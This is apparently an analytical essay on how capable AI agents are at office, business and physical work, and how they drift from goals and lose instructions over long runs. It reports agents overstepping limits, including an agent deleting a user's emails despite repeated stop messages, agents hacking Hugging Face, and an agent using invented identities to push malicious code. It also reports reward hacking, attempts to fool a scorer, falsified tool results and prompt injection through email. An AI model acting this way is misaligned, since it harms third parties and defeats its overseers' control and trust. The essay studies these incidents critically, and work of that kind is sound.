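The natural way for a coding agent to do work outside software is with scripts. Anthropic's Barry Zhang, quoted by Willison, explained the company's move towards general agents by saying that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a program that runs typed commands). Other products connect directly to a user's accounts. Google's Gemini Spark, for instance, can work in Gmail, Calendar and Google Docs. According to a Google post that Willison quotes, each Spark task runs in a fresh, isolated virtual machine, and the user's credentials stay encrypted and hidden from the agent, so it can use an account without being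 able to copy the password.

Some obstacles are mundane. The scheduled tasks that Anthropic added to Cowork in February 2026 ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. If the laptop was asleep at 3 a.m., an order scheduled for then would have waited until someone opened it.

Messages also let other people influence the agent. A supplier's email could include an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the shop's customer list. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as information. Willison looked for an explanation of how Spark would handle this risk and found mainly the isolation measures above, which do more to limit the damage from a successful attack than to prevent one.

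An AI agent is not a legal person, so if it orders 50,000 boxes by mistake, its owner will probably have to pay for them or argue with the supplier. A $500 card limit would prevent that mistake but also block a sensible $600 order. People can raise these limits in minutes, so an agent's access can grow much faster than its ability. Withholding a password doesn't always keep an agent out, since several broke into outside systems in 2026.

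Agents mostly depend on people for physical work. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices, including a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, with manufacturing support from the company Diode. Like many human designers, the agent needed a manufacturer.

Robots may reduce this dependence. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for the previous Fable model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that real robots under its control unscrewed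 a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. These are the developer's own results and chosen demonstrations, and mistakes in a simulation have no physical consequences. Still, a general model more than doubled its predecessor's score on work very unlike programming.

### Too much access to an inbox

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails after compaction had removed her instruction to confirm first. It had more access than its job required, because she only wanted suggestions, and it could have made those by reading her inbox without being able to change it.

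Screenshots that Willison reproduces show that one of the commands the agent then issued was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't already on a list to keep. They also show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, telling the agent at 6:01 not to do that, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, all without effect.

Her instruction was only text in the prompt. If she had connected the agent through an account that could read emails but not delete them, the restriction would still have applied after the instruction was lost.

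It is less clear how much the model was at fault. An assistant who had forgotten the original instruction should still have stopped when Yue objected. But some harnesses hold new messages until the current run ends, and if this one did, the model processed her objections too late. A more reliable model would have helped if her objections arrived in time. Either way, a stop button that halts the program directly would have been safer than a message asking the agent to stop.

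### Using a computer as an office worker does

The most detailed evidence on ordinary computer work comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, part of the University of Hong Kong. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld.

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds the right amounts among messy receipts, compares them with bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an older report. An email that changes the claim can arrive while it is working. The evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about it. A second model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

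Yuan and colleagues built their own versions of 31 websites, including email and banking services, partly because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. This makes runs comparable but removes some obstacles that an agent would meet on the real sites, where its success rate would probably be lower.

Each task in the benchmark has 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim has the right account code. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines full completion as the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. Mistaking the partial score for full completion can make agents look more than twice as capable as they are.

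| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with changes to the tasks and grading |
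| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of the tasks |

Both results for Claude Opus 5 come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard lists the same effort level and type of tool for both runs, but their full completion rates differ by 13 percentage points. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, an independent tracker, notes that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which may explain part of the gap. Both results are large improvements on Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best score in June.

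OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task to reach its 72.6%, based on simulated times for each step. The median task takes a person 96 minutes, so Astra is fairly fast. But 72.6% is a partial-credit score, not the share of tasks it finished. These leaderboards list both figures for three other configurations with partial-credit scores between 69% and 74%: Muse Spark 1.3, Claude Opus 5 at a lower effort level, and an agent from Simular. They fully completed between 28% and 39% of tasks. Astra's completion rate may be similar, although OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline.

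The value of a partial result depends on the job. Claude Opus 4.8 must have earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. A half-edited video could save someone an hour, but a half-finished expense claim with the wrong bank charge might take longer to correct than to redo, especially if the agent has already submitted it.

Those attempts were also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6% of them, so the developers spent about $350 for each task it finished. GPT-5.5 finished fewer tasks but cost about $200 for each one it finished.

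### A pop-up that moves

The agents' mistakes on *OSWorld 2.0* seldom came from not knowing how to click or write code. In one task, the agent handles purchase orders while colleagues send messages that change the rules, the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed a colleague's approval.

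GPT-5.5 often took this sort of shortcut. It put 78% of its effort into code, programming interfaces and files, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those methods and the visible screen. Editing a file directly can be much faster than clicking through a program, but it may bypass rules that the program enforces, which is how skill at code made a mistake easier in this case.

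In another task, the agent has to book a hotel while a promotional pop-up moves around the page. It takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks where it was, but the button has already moved. A person would close the pop-up without thinking about it. A more intelligent model would still miss if its screenshots were several seconds old, so the agent needs faster or more continuous vision as well as better reasoning.

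Because of demands like these, tasks that people can do quickly are often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five models in this comparison (an average partial score above 70%), and 44% were hard (an average below 30%).

Agents also put less than 7% of their effort into detecting and repairing their own errors. On long software projects, they recover from most errors because a failed command produces an error message. A wrong account code on a claim produces no such message, so the agent has to check its work against the rules to notice the mistake.

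### Projects that professionals had already finished

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, from law to manufacturing, and more than 250 experts helped to build it. The tasks come from people who had already done the work for their jobs, often over days or weeks. One task is to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race. Another is to write instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts. If the cutting tool would collide with something, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the path is.

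The benchmark tests breadth much more than judgement. Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks with a measurable result. Designing a role-playing game is unsuitable, in their example, because nobody can check the result objectively, but reproducing an existing game is suitable because a program can compare the two versions.

GPT-5.5 in Codex did best on the 152 tasks in the original public set, fully passing 24.0%. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%. No configuration passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, so lack of time did not cause most failures.

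Scores have risen since then. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, with Qwen 4 and Gemini 4 Carbon within about a percentage point. Because the benchmark version changed, the 23-point rise isn't an exact measure of progress, but the tasks would have had to change considerably to produce a rise that large without better agents.

Freelance projects offer a more direct comparison with people. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects were worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's version at least as good.

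The best agent achieved 2.5% when the index launched. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The center gave the newer models a stronger harness, which may account for part of the sixfold rise.

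A success rate of 15.8% means that a client who replaced freelancers with agents would get work of professional quality on about one project in six. This is a demanding standard, because a customer might well accept a slightly worse logo for a few dollars. But the client would also have to recognise which projects met the standard. The index's evaluators do this by comparing each result with a professional's version, which an ordinary client wouldn't have.

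In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index of freelance projects and two other benchmarks of professional work, and found the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that agents could do a whole job. A freelance designer also finds clients, works out what they want and handles complaints, and someone has already done much of this by the time a project enters the index.

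### Running a business

Routine business work falls between a single project and a whole job. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AutomationBench has 600 public workflows in 47 simulated business applications. The records include misleading entries, and the agent has to follow company policies. A program then checks the final state of the applications, so an agent that only claims to have issued a refund, for example, gets no credit for it.

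Hindustan Times gives scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. If an agent scoring near 50% had an even chance of getting any refund or order wrong, someone at the company would have to check them all. But an agent could also score near 50% by always succeeding at some workflows and always failing at others, and the company could then safely hand over the ones it always gets right.

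The best agents also fail most tasks on several narrower benchmarks that Snorkel AI lists. The top scores are 46.0% on legal workflows, 30.5% on insurance underwriting decisions, 27.8% on manufacturing decisions and 18.4% on tasks in managing sales operations. These scores do not clearly show that agents are much weaker outside software, because the top scores on the software benchmarks on the same page also vary widely. The best agent resolves 65.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but only 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which tests code changes that affect several files. The top score on a set of scientific workflows is 68.1%, higher than on either of these software benchmarks.

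Developers build benchmarks from tasks that current agents often fail, so the gap between an 18% score in sales and a 66% score in software may be due more to the choice of tasks than to differences between the two fields. A fair comparison needs tasks that are equally difficult for people.

Running the company itself would be a much more open-ended goal. The writer Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other ambitious requests that thezvi lists. An agent with that goal would need a product, customers, a bank account and a registered owner, so it would have to use every route in the table above. It would also have to decide what to sell, which is a judgement task, although profit would eventually provide a score.

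Developers measure a simpler form of this skill with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 corrects the model's results on this test. The model did best at the "high" effort setting, whereas the company had first reported "max". More computation on each decision evidently didn't guarantee better results. Money is also easy to track in a simulation, and the losses aren't real. A shop owner who gives an agent the company card has to consider the largest loss it could cause as well as the average profit.

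### An hour of software and an hour of office work

METR has found that time horizons differ greatly between fields. The time people take to complete tasks provides a rough way to compare software work with the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

1. On computer tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24%.
2. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, predicts about 75% success on a software task of 45 minutes.
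3. On computer tasks of more than 163 minutes, every model in the comparison had a success rate of zero. The same METR curve predicts about 57% on a three-hour software task.

If METR's curve applied to computer use, these newer models would have a 50% horizon of well under 45 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours in software, so coding skill seems to carry over only partly to computer use.

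The two sets of times are not quite equivalent. METR's times come from people who are new to the code, while the times for the computer tasks come from two annotators who knew the benchmark. Even if the annotators were ten times as fast as newcomers, so that a 45-minute computer task corresponded to 7.5 hours on METR's scale, the curve would predict 44% success, about twice what the agents achieved.

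A stricter standard of success may explain more of the difference. An agent fails a computer task if it misses any one of about 27 checkpoints, such as the name of a file. Many software tasks have strict tests too, but an agent can often run similar tests before it submits the code. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the trend in software horizons transfers only partly to general computer use, because some short tasks require vision and timing that agents lack.

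The models tested on these computer tasks date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones do better. The median task takes 96 minutes, so if Claude Opus 5 does complete 44% of the tasks, its 50% horizon for computer use could be approaching an hour or more. The range of work agents can do appears to be growing quickly from a low level, as the length of the software tasks they can complete did.

### Model, access or training

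On these benchmarks, the agents had the accounts, files and programs they needed. They were never asked for an identity document and could not run out of money, so missing access can't explain most of their failures. In the shop, a locked account might stop the agent however capable it was, so missing access explains more of the failures in real deployments than on benchmarks.

Trouble with graphical interfaces is not the main cause either. Sun and colleagues identified 105 tasks that an agent can do entirely with typed commands, the kind of interface that suits it best. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3% of them, almost the same as its overall rate. It scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established set of command-line tasks, but the professional tasks are longer and harder, so their subject matter can't account for the whole difference.

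The harness seems to matter less than the model, with some large exceptions. Sun and colleagues estimate that changing the model makes about three times as much difference. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of their tasks in five harnesses, while different models in the OpenClaw harness passed between 4.3% and 21.1%. GPT-5.4, however, passed 20.5% in OpenClaw and only 7.2% in Codex, so a poorly matched harness can evidently prevent a model from completing most of the tasks it could otherwise do.

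Ma and colleagues also found that the harness had a sizeable effect on *OSWorld 2.0*. Their harness, which has a separate planner, worker and evaluator, raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of 34 tasks. On the complete set, it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's full-completion rate from 2.8% to 8.3%. Both agents still failed most of the tasks.

That leaves the model as the largest source of the gap on these tests, and much of its weakness seems to come from a lack of professional knowledge. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In roughly three-quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach. It often wrote an improvised script when a professional would have used specialised software. About a third of the public tasks are designed mainly for programs with a graphical interface, yet most agents rarely used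 one.

Training may explain this. Programming tasks with automatic tests are plentiful, whereas a realistic underwriting case requires private records and an expert to prepare the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have had far more practice with tools in fields close to code than in specialised professions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have similar strengths and weaknesses, which fits this explanation. Both do best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, less well in business and law, and worst in education, where their average partial scores are below 25%.

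The pattern is only suggestive. Agriculture isn't obviously similar to programming, unless its tasks are mostly data analysis, and education tasks may simply be harder. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's gains with robots extend to robot tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, which is some evidence that skill can spread beyond the training tasks. A better test would be to train one model on several thousand new underwriting tasks and an otherwise identical model on the same number of new programming tasks. If only the first improved much at underwriting, a shortage of practice would be a convincing explanation. If both improved at it about equally, general ability would matter more.

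A shortage of training tasks is easier to overcome than a permanent limit of the models would be, but somebody has to build the tasks. Sun and colleagues observe that progress in a field tends to accelerate once the field has a widely used benchmark with checkable results. Underwriting and video editing could therefore follow software fairly quickly, because experts can write down what a correct result looks like. Progress in finding customers for a new business will probably be slower, because the results depend on how other people respond and an agent would need permission to spend real money to practise.

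## Holding a goal over a long run, and acting beyond the task

An agent that works for days can lose its goal, as Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait before deleting emails. It can also keep the goal but pursue it by means nobody allowed, such as breaking into a supplier's computer to find the lowest price for boxes. The persistence test covers both failures. Experiments have measured how well agents keep to a goal, but most of the evidence about forbidden means comes from two incidents in July 2026.

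### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. To measure it, researchers give an agent an explicit goal, let it work for many steps in an environment that pushes it towards a different one, and compare its choices with those it makes without that pressure. For example, a shop's agent told to cut packaging waste might spend 90% of its budget on recycled boxes when left alone. If that share falls to 60% after a hundred messages from a manager about profit, a simple drift score is the difference, 0.3.

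Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran early experiments of this kind. They also tested for drift after an agent had pursued one goal as a means to another. For example, an agent that has to save money before it can buy better boxes might keep saving. Every agent they tested drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when someone applied pressure, though some drifted much less than others. The agents also became more prone to continuing patterns as their context filled up. This weakness is natural in a program trained to continue text, because a history with 200 orders for cheap boxes makes another such order more probable, regardless of the instruction at the top.

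*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which built on the same code, found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps. But some of them drifted when they took over a run from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 kept to the goal most consistently.

Thirty steps is a short run, since the median run on SWE-Marathon was nearly 80 times as long. *Inherited Goal Drift* itself cites catastrophic failures by capable models in Vending-Bench runs of more than 20 million tokens. Long tasks also normally involve agents taking over from one another, because harnesses start new sessions from old notes and pass jobs between planners and workers. An agent can therefore inherit an earlier agent's mistake.

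Agents can also drift more readily towards some values than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security or privacy, and put comments in the code that argued for one side. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy, but mostly kept instructions that supported those values. Violations tended to become more frequent as a run went on, especially under pressure. The experiments covered three models and three pairs of values, all related to safety, so they don't show whether agents also drift towards other preferences, such as a favourite programming style.

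Even an agent that drifts towards privacy can cause problems for a developer who needs full customer records in a test system. The agent would follow her instruction on Monday but have stopped by Wednesday, and a check at the start of the run would not reveal the problem.

### What a summary keeps and what it loses

Long runs also cause a more abrupt loss when compaction replaces the agent's history with a summary. The most thorough test of this so far is *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which ran four models on three sets of long tasks: replicating research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models.

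Frequent summaries had little effect on most scores. The GPT models summarised their history 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, 160,000 tokens, and about twice or less at the highest, 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at both thresholds. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one of the three benchmarks with frequent summaries, as its score for replicating papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Each set-up had only two runs per task, so the comparison could have missed modest effects.

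The summaries omitted rules much more often than goals. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, one rule was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing by the tenth.

These figures suggest that most of the loss comes early. If every summary lost a third of the remaining rules, only about 0.05 of the original three would survive ten summaries (3 × (2/3)^10). In fact about one survived, which implies that each summary after the first lost only about 7% of what remained. This may be partly because models differ a lot. If some restate the rules in every summary and others drop them at once, the average would fall steeply and then level off.

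Goals survive summarising because they leave traces elsewhere. An agent rebuilding a program can open its half-finished code and see what it was doing, but the code doesn't record that it must not use the internet. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in real conversations between developers and agents, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They also cite an earlier test, COMPINT, in which instructions such as not deleting emails before the user confirms survived about 17% of the time. COMPINT mostly used weaker models, but its instructions were of the same kind as Yue's.

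An agent can therefore keep working toward its goal for days but lose the limits on how it may reach it. The obvious remedy is to put the limits in a file that the harness reloads after every summary. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, saving the complete history to disk, where the agent could search it, did not raise scores. An agent also has no particular reason to search for a rule that is no longer in its context.

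*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from a slower process, in which a rule stays in the context but influences the model less as the surrounding text grows. Frequent summaries keep the context short, which should help the remaining rules keep their influence, but each summary could also delete one of them.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary of their history could also misjudge where they were in the task. It took moments from real runs and, at each one, sampled 24 possible next actions with the full history and 24 with a summary in its place. An agent repairing the date parser might hand in its work before running the full test suite, or fix the same line twice. The experiments don't settle whether the summary left information out, distorted it, or included the right information but the model failed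 to use it.

### A wrong aim or no aim

When a run ends in the wrong place, the agent may have been heading there all along, or it may have wandered. The "hot mess" argument, on which the third view of coding agents partly relies, is that AI failures are mostly wandering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They repeated each task many times and split the average error into two parts:

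error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and 1 if the results scatter around the right answer.

Suppose the shop's owner asks for 5,000 boxes, and three agents each handle the same request many times. The table lists their errors in thousands of boxes.

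| What the agent orders | Average order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,000 or 6,000, equally often | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 or 7,000, equally often | 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent in the top row behaves as if 6,000 were its target. The agent below it makes equally large mistakes, but in no consistent direction.

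For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence here is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that this attempt failed.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could have produced this result, so they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't establish that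 greater length causes incoherence, since an attempt may be long because the model had already gone wrong.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, they were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to move steadily towards it.

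The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support a narrower claim. On a coding task, a test that the agent fails every time counts as bias even if the agent can't write the code, so bias doesn't always indicate a wrong goal. If an agent passes a test by a trick, the measure records no error. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought passing the check meant doing the job. They worry that where the two differ, models will consistently pursue what training rewarded, and that this kind of bias will dominate as other errors shrink.

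Harnesses may already be shifting the balance from random errors towards systematic ones. Averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance in proportion to their number and leaves the bias unchanged. An outer loop that retries until a check passes has a similar effect, because it discards the unlucky attempts. The remaining failures are those that happen every time and tricks that pass the check. Retrying only works when a bad attempt can be thrown away, which is true of most code but not of an order already placed for 50,000 boxes.

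The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: only a tiny share of all possible systems consistently optimise a fixed goal. That is true, but only a tiny share of possible programs can compile C, and training has produced models that write C compilers. Whether training produces models that steadily pursue a goal depends on what it rewards. The models in the study also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

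### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of them attacked the same company, which would not have happened if they had only wandered.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. From 11 July, roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed private records and code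 and shared them with one another. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The trouble began when agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every task, according to a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained their answers. They spent the following days trying to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

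OpenAI wasn't using the second check. Any of these agents could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had, so the attack didn't help them reach their goal. They were very persistent but judged very poorly whether the effort was necessary.

The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 in helping the other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and understanding the scorer was the main one for around 60. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although it was one of the two models in the attack, and they found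 that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. These concerns rarely made much difference. Of the about 1,300 agents whose records the investigators had, only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

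The attack ended before the agents had achieved their goal. A large share of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of something outside the agents' control, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined by the end of the period the investigation covered.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident while comparing seven models on a security exercise in simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Most were part of a sustained effort by one agent.

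Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. The true difference between the models could therefore be smaller or larger than these figures.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

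According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Errors in the set-up had led some agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, which resembles what happened with ExploitGym. But others acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't instructed any of the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

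Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented the case as part of a growing problem of control. AISI is more cautious, because it observed only a few events under unusual conditions and can't estimate how often agents would behave like this elsewhere. It also isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, but it still shows how far the agent would go to finish a task.

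### Useful subgoals or a test score

These incidents have two possible interpretations. One is that agents have begun to pursue the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, such as gaining resources and protecting themselves. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls that incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The other is that training has made agents over-eager to pass whatever test they are given, and that the behaviour ends when the test ends. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

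The agents' search for resources fits the prediction well. They collected passwords, recruited helpers and gained control of shared computers because these looked useful, although nobody had told them to. Some went further than their own task required. In their reasoning, agents mentioned building general capabilities that might help the other agents later, without any particular use in mind.

Self-preservation is harder to interpret. Several agents agreed to risky experiments that could end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One with a large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An urge to survive would have prevented this, but Bostrom argues only that an agent will protect itself when that helps it reach its goal. Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a pass, so a wish to help the group would be reason enough to volunteer.

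That wish doesn't fit well with the idea that agents care only about their own score. Such an agent would have let the others do the work, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Training could explain this more simply than loyalty. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations, so they may have kept doing it where nobody wanted them to.

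Bostrom also predicted that agents would guard their final goals against change, but the evidence here suggests otherwise. OpenAI had assigned each agent one task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, often soon after reading about it. Agents that guarded their goals would have been harder to recruit. Their behaviour looks very much like inherited drift, because they found a long record of others working on a different project and continued it.

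The agents made little effort to hide from people. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent falsified tool results, but all of these were small trials, and the stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. In AISI's runs, one agent did edit its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged them in public, but it was deceiving a person who was keeping it from the solution, rather than protecting itself from the people running the test. An agent with lasting aims of its own would have had more reason to worry about its operators.

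On the whole, the agents seem to have pursued real subgoals to reach a narrow goal. This is compatible with the theory, which doesn't require a grand final goal. Passwords can be useful even to an agent that is only trying to get a good test score. The predicted behaviour can therefore appear in systems with no goals beyond the task, provided that the task is hard and the run is long.

Schneier's comparison to a genie that takes wishes literally fits the AISI case better than the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, ExploitGym's instructions stated that only the intended method would count, and the agents discussed that rule at length. They understood what people wanted but pursued the score anyway, as in other cases of reward hacking.

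Their persistence seems inconsistent with the behaviour of the agents that settled for a "good result" when packing circles. This may be because an agent stops once its result looks acceptable, even if a better one exists. An impossible task never produces an acceptable result, so an agent trained to persist keeps going. If so, the same model could give up early on an open-ended research question and work for days on a broken test. However, the two cases involved different models, and the one behind most of the attack was unusually persistent.

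Neither incident shows what the agents would have done after passing. Most of the important agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped running before they could find out whether they had passed, and AISI shut its runs down. The claim that such behaviour ends with the task therefore rests mainly on ordinary jobs, where agents hand in their work and stop. This claim may be harder to test on newer models. OpenAI reports, in a system card quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

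A project can also continue after the agents that began it have stopped. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents were using to exchange messages, which erased everything they had written. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again. The agent that started the main message board later passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some time after 13 July, another group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's conventions. Each run was limited, but later agents used the written record to continue the project, just as an agent uses a progress log to continue an ordinary software project in a new session.
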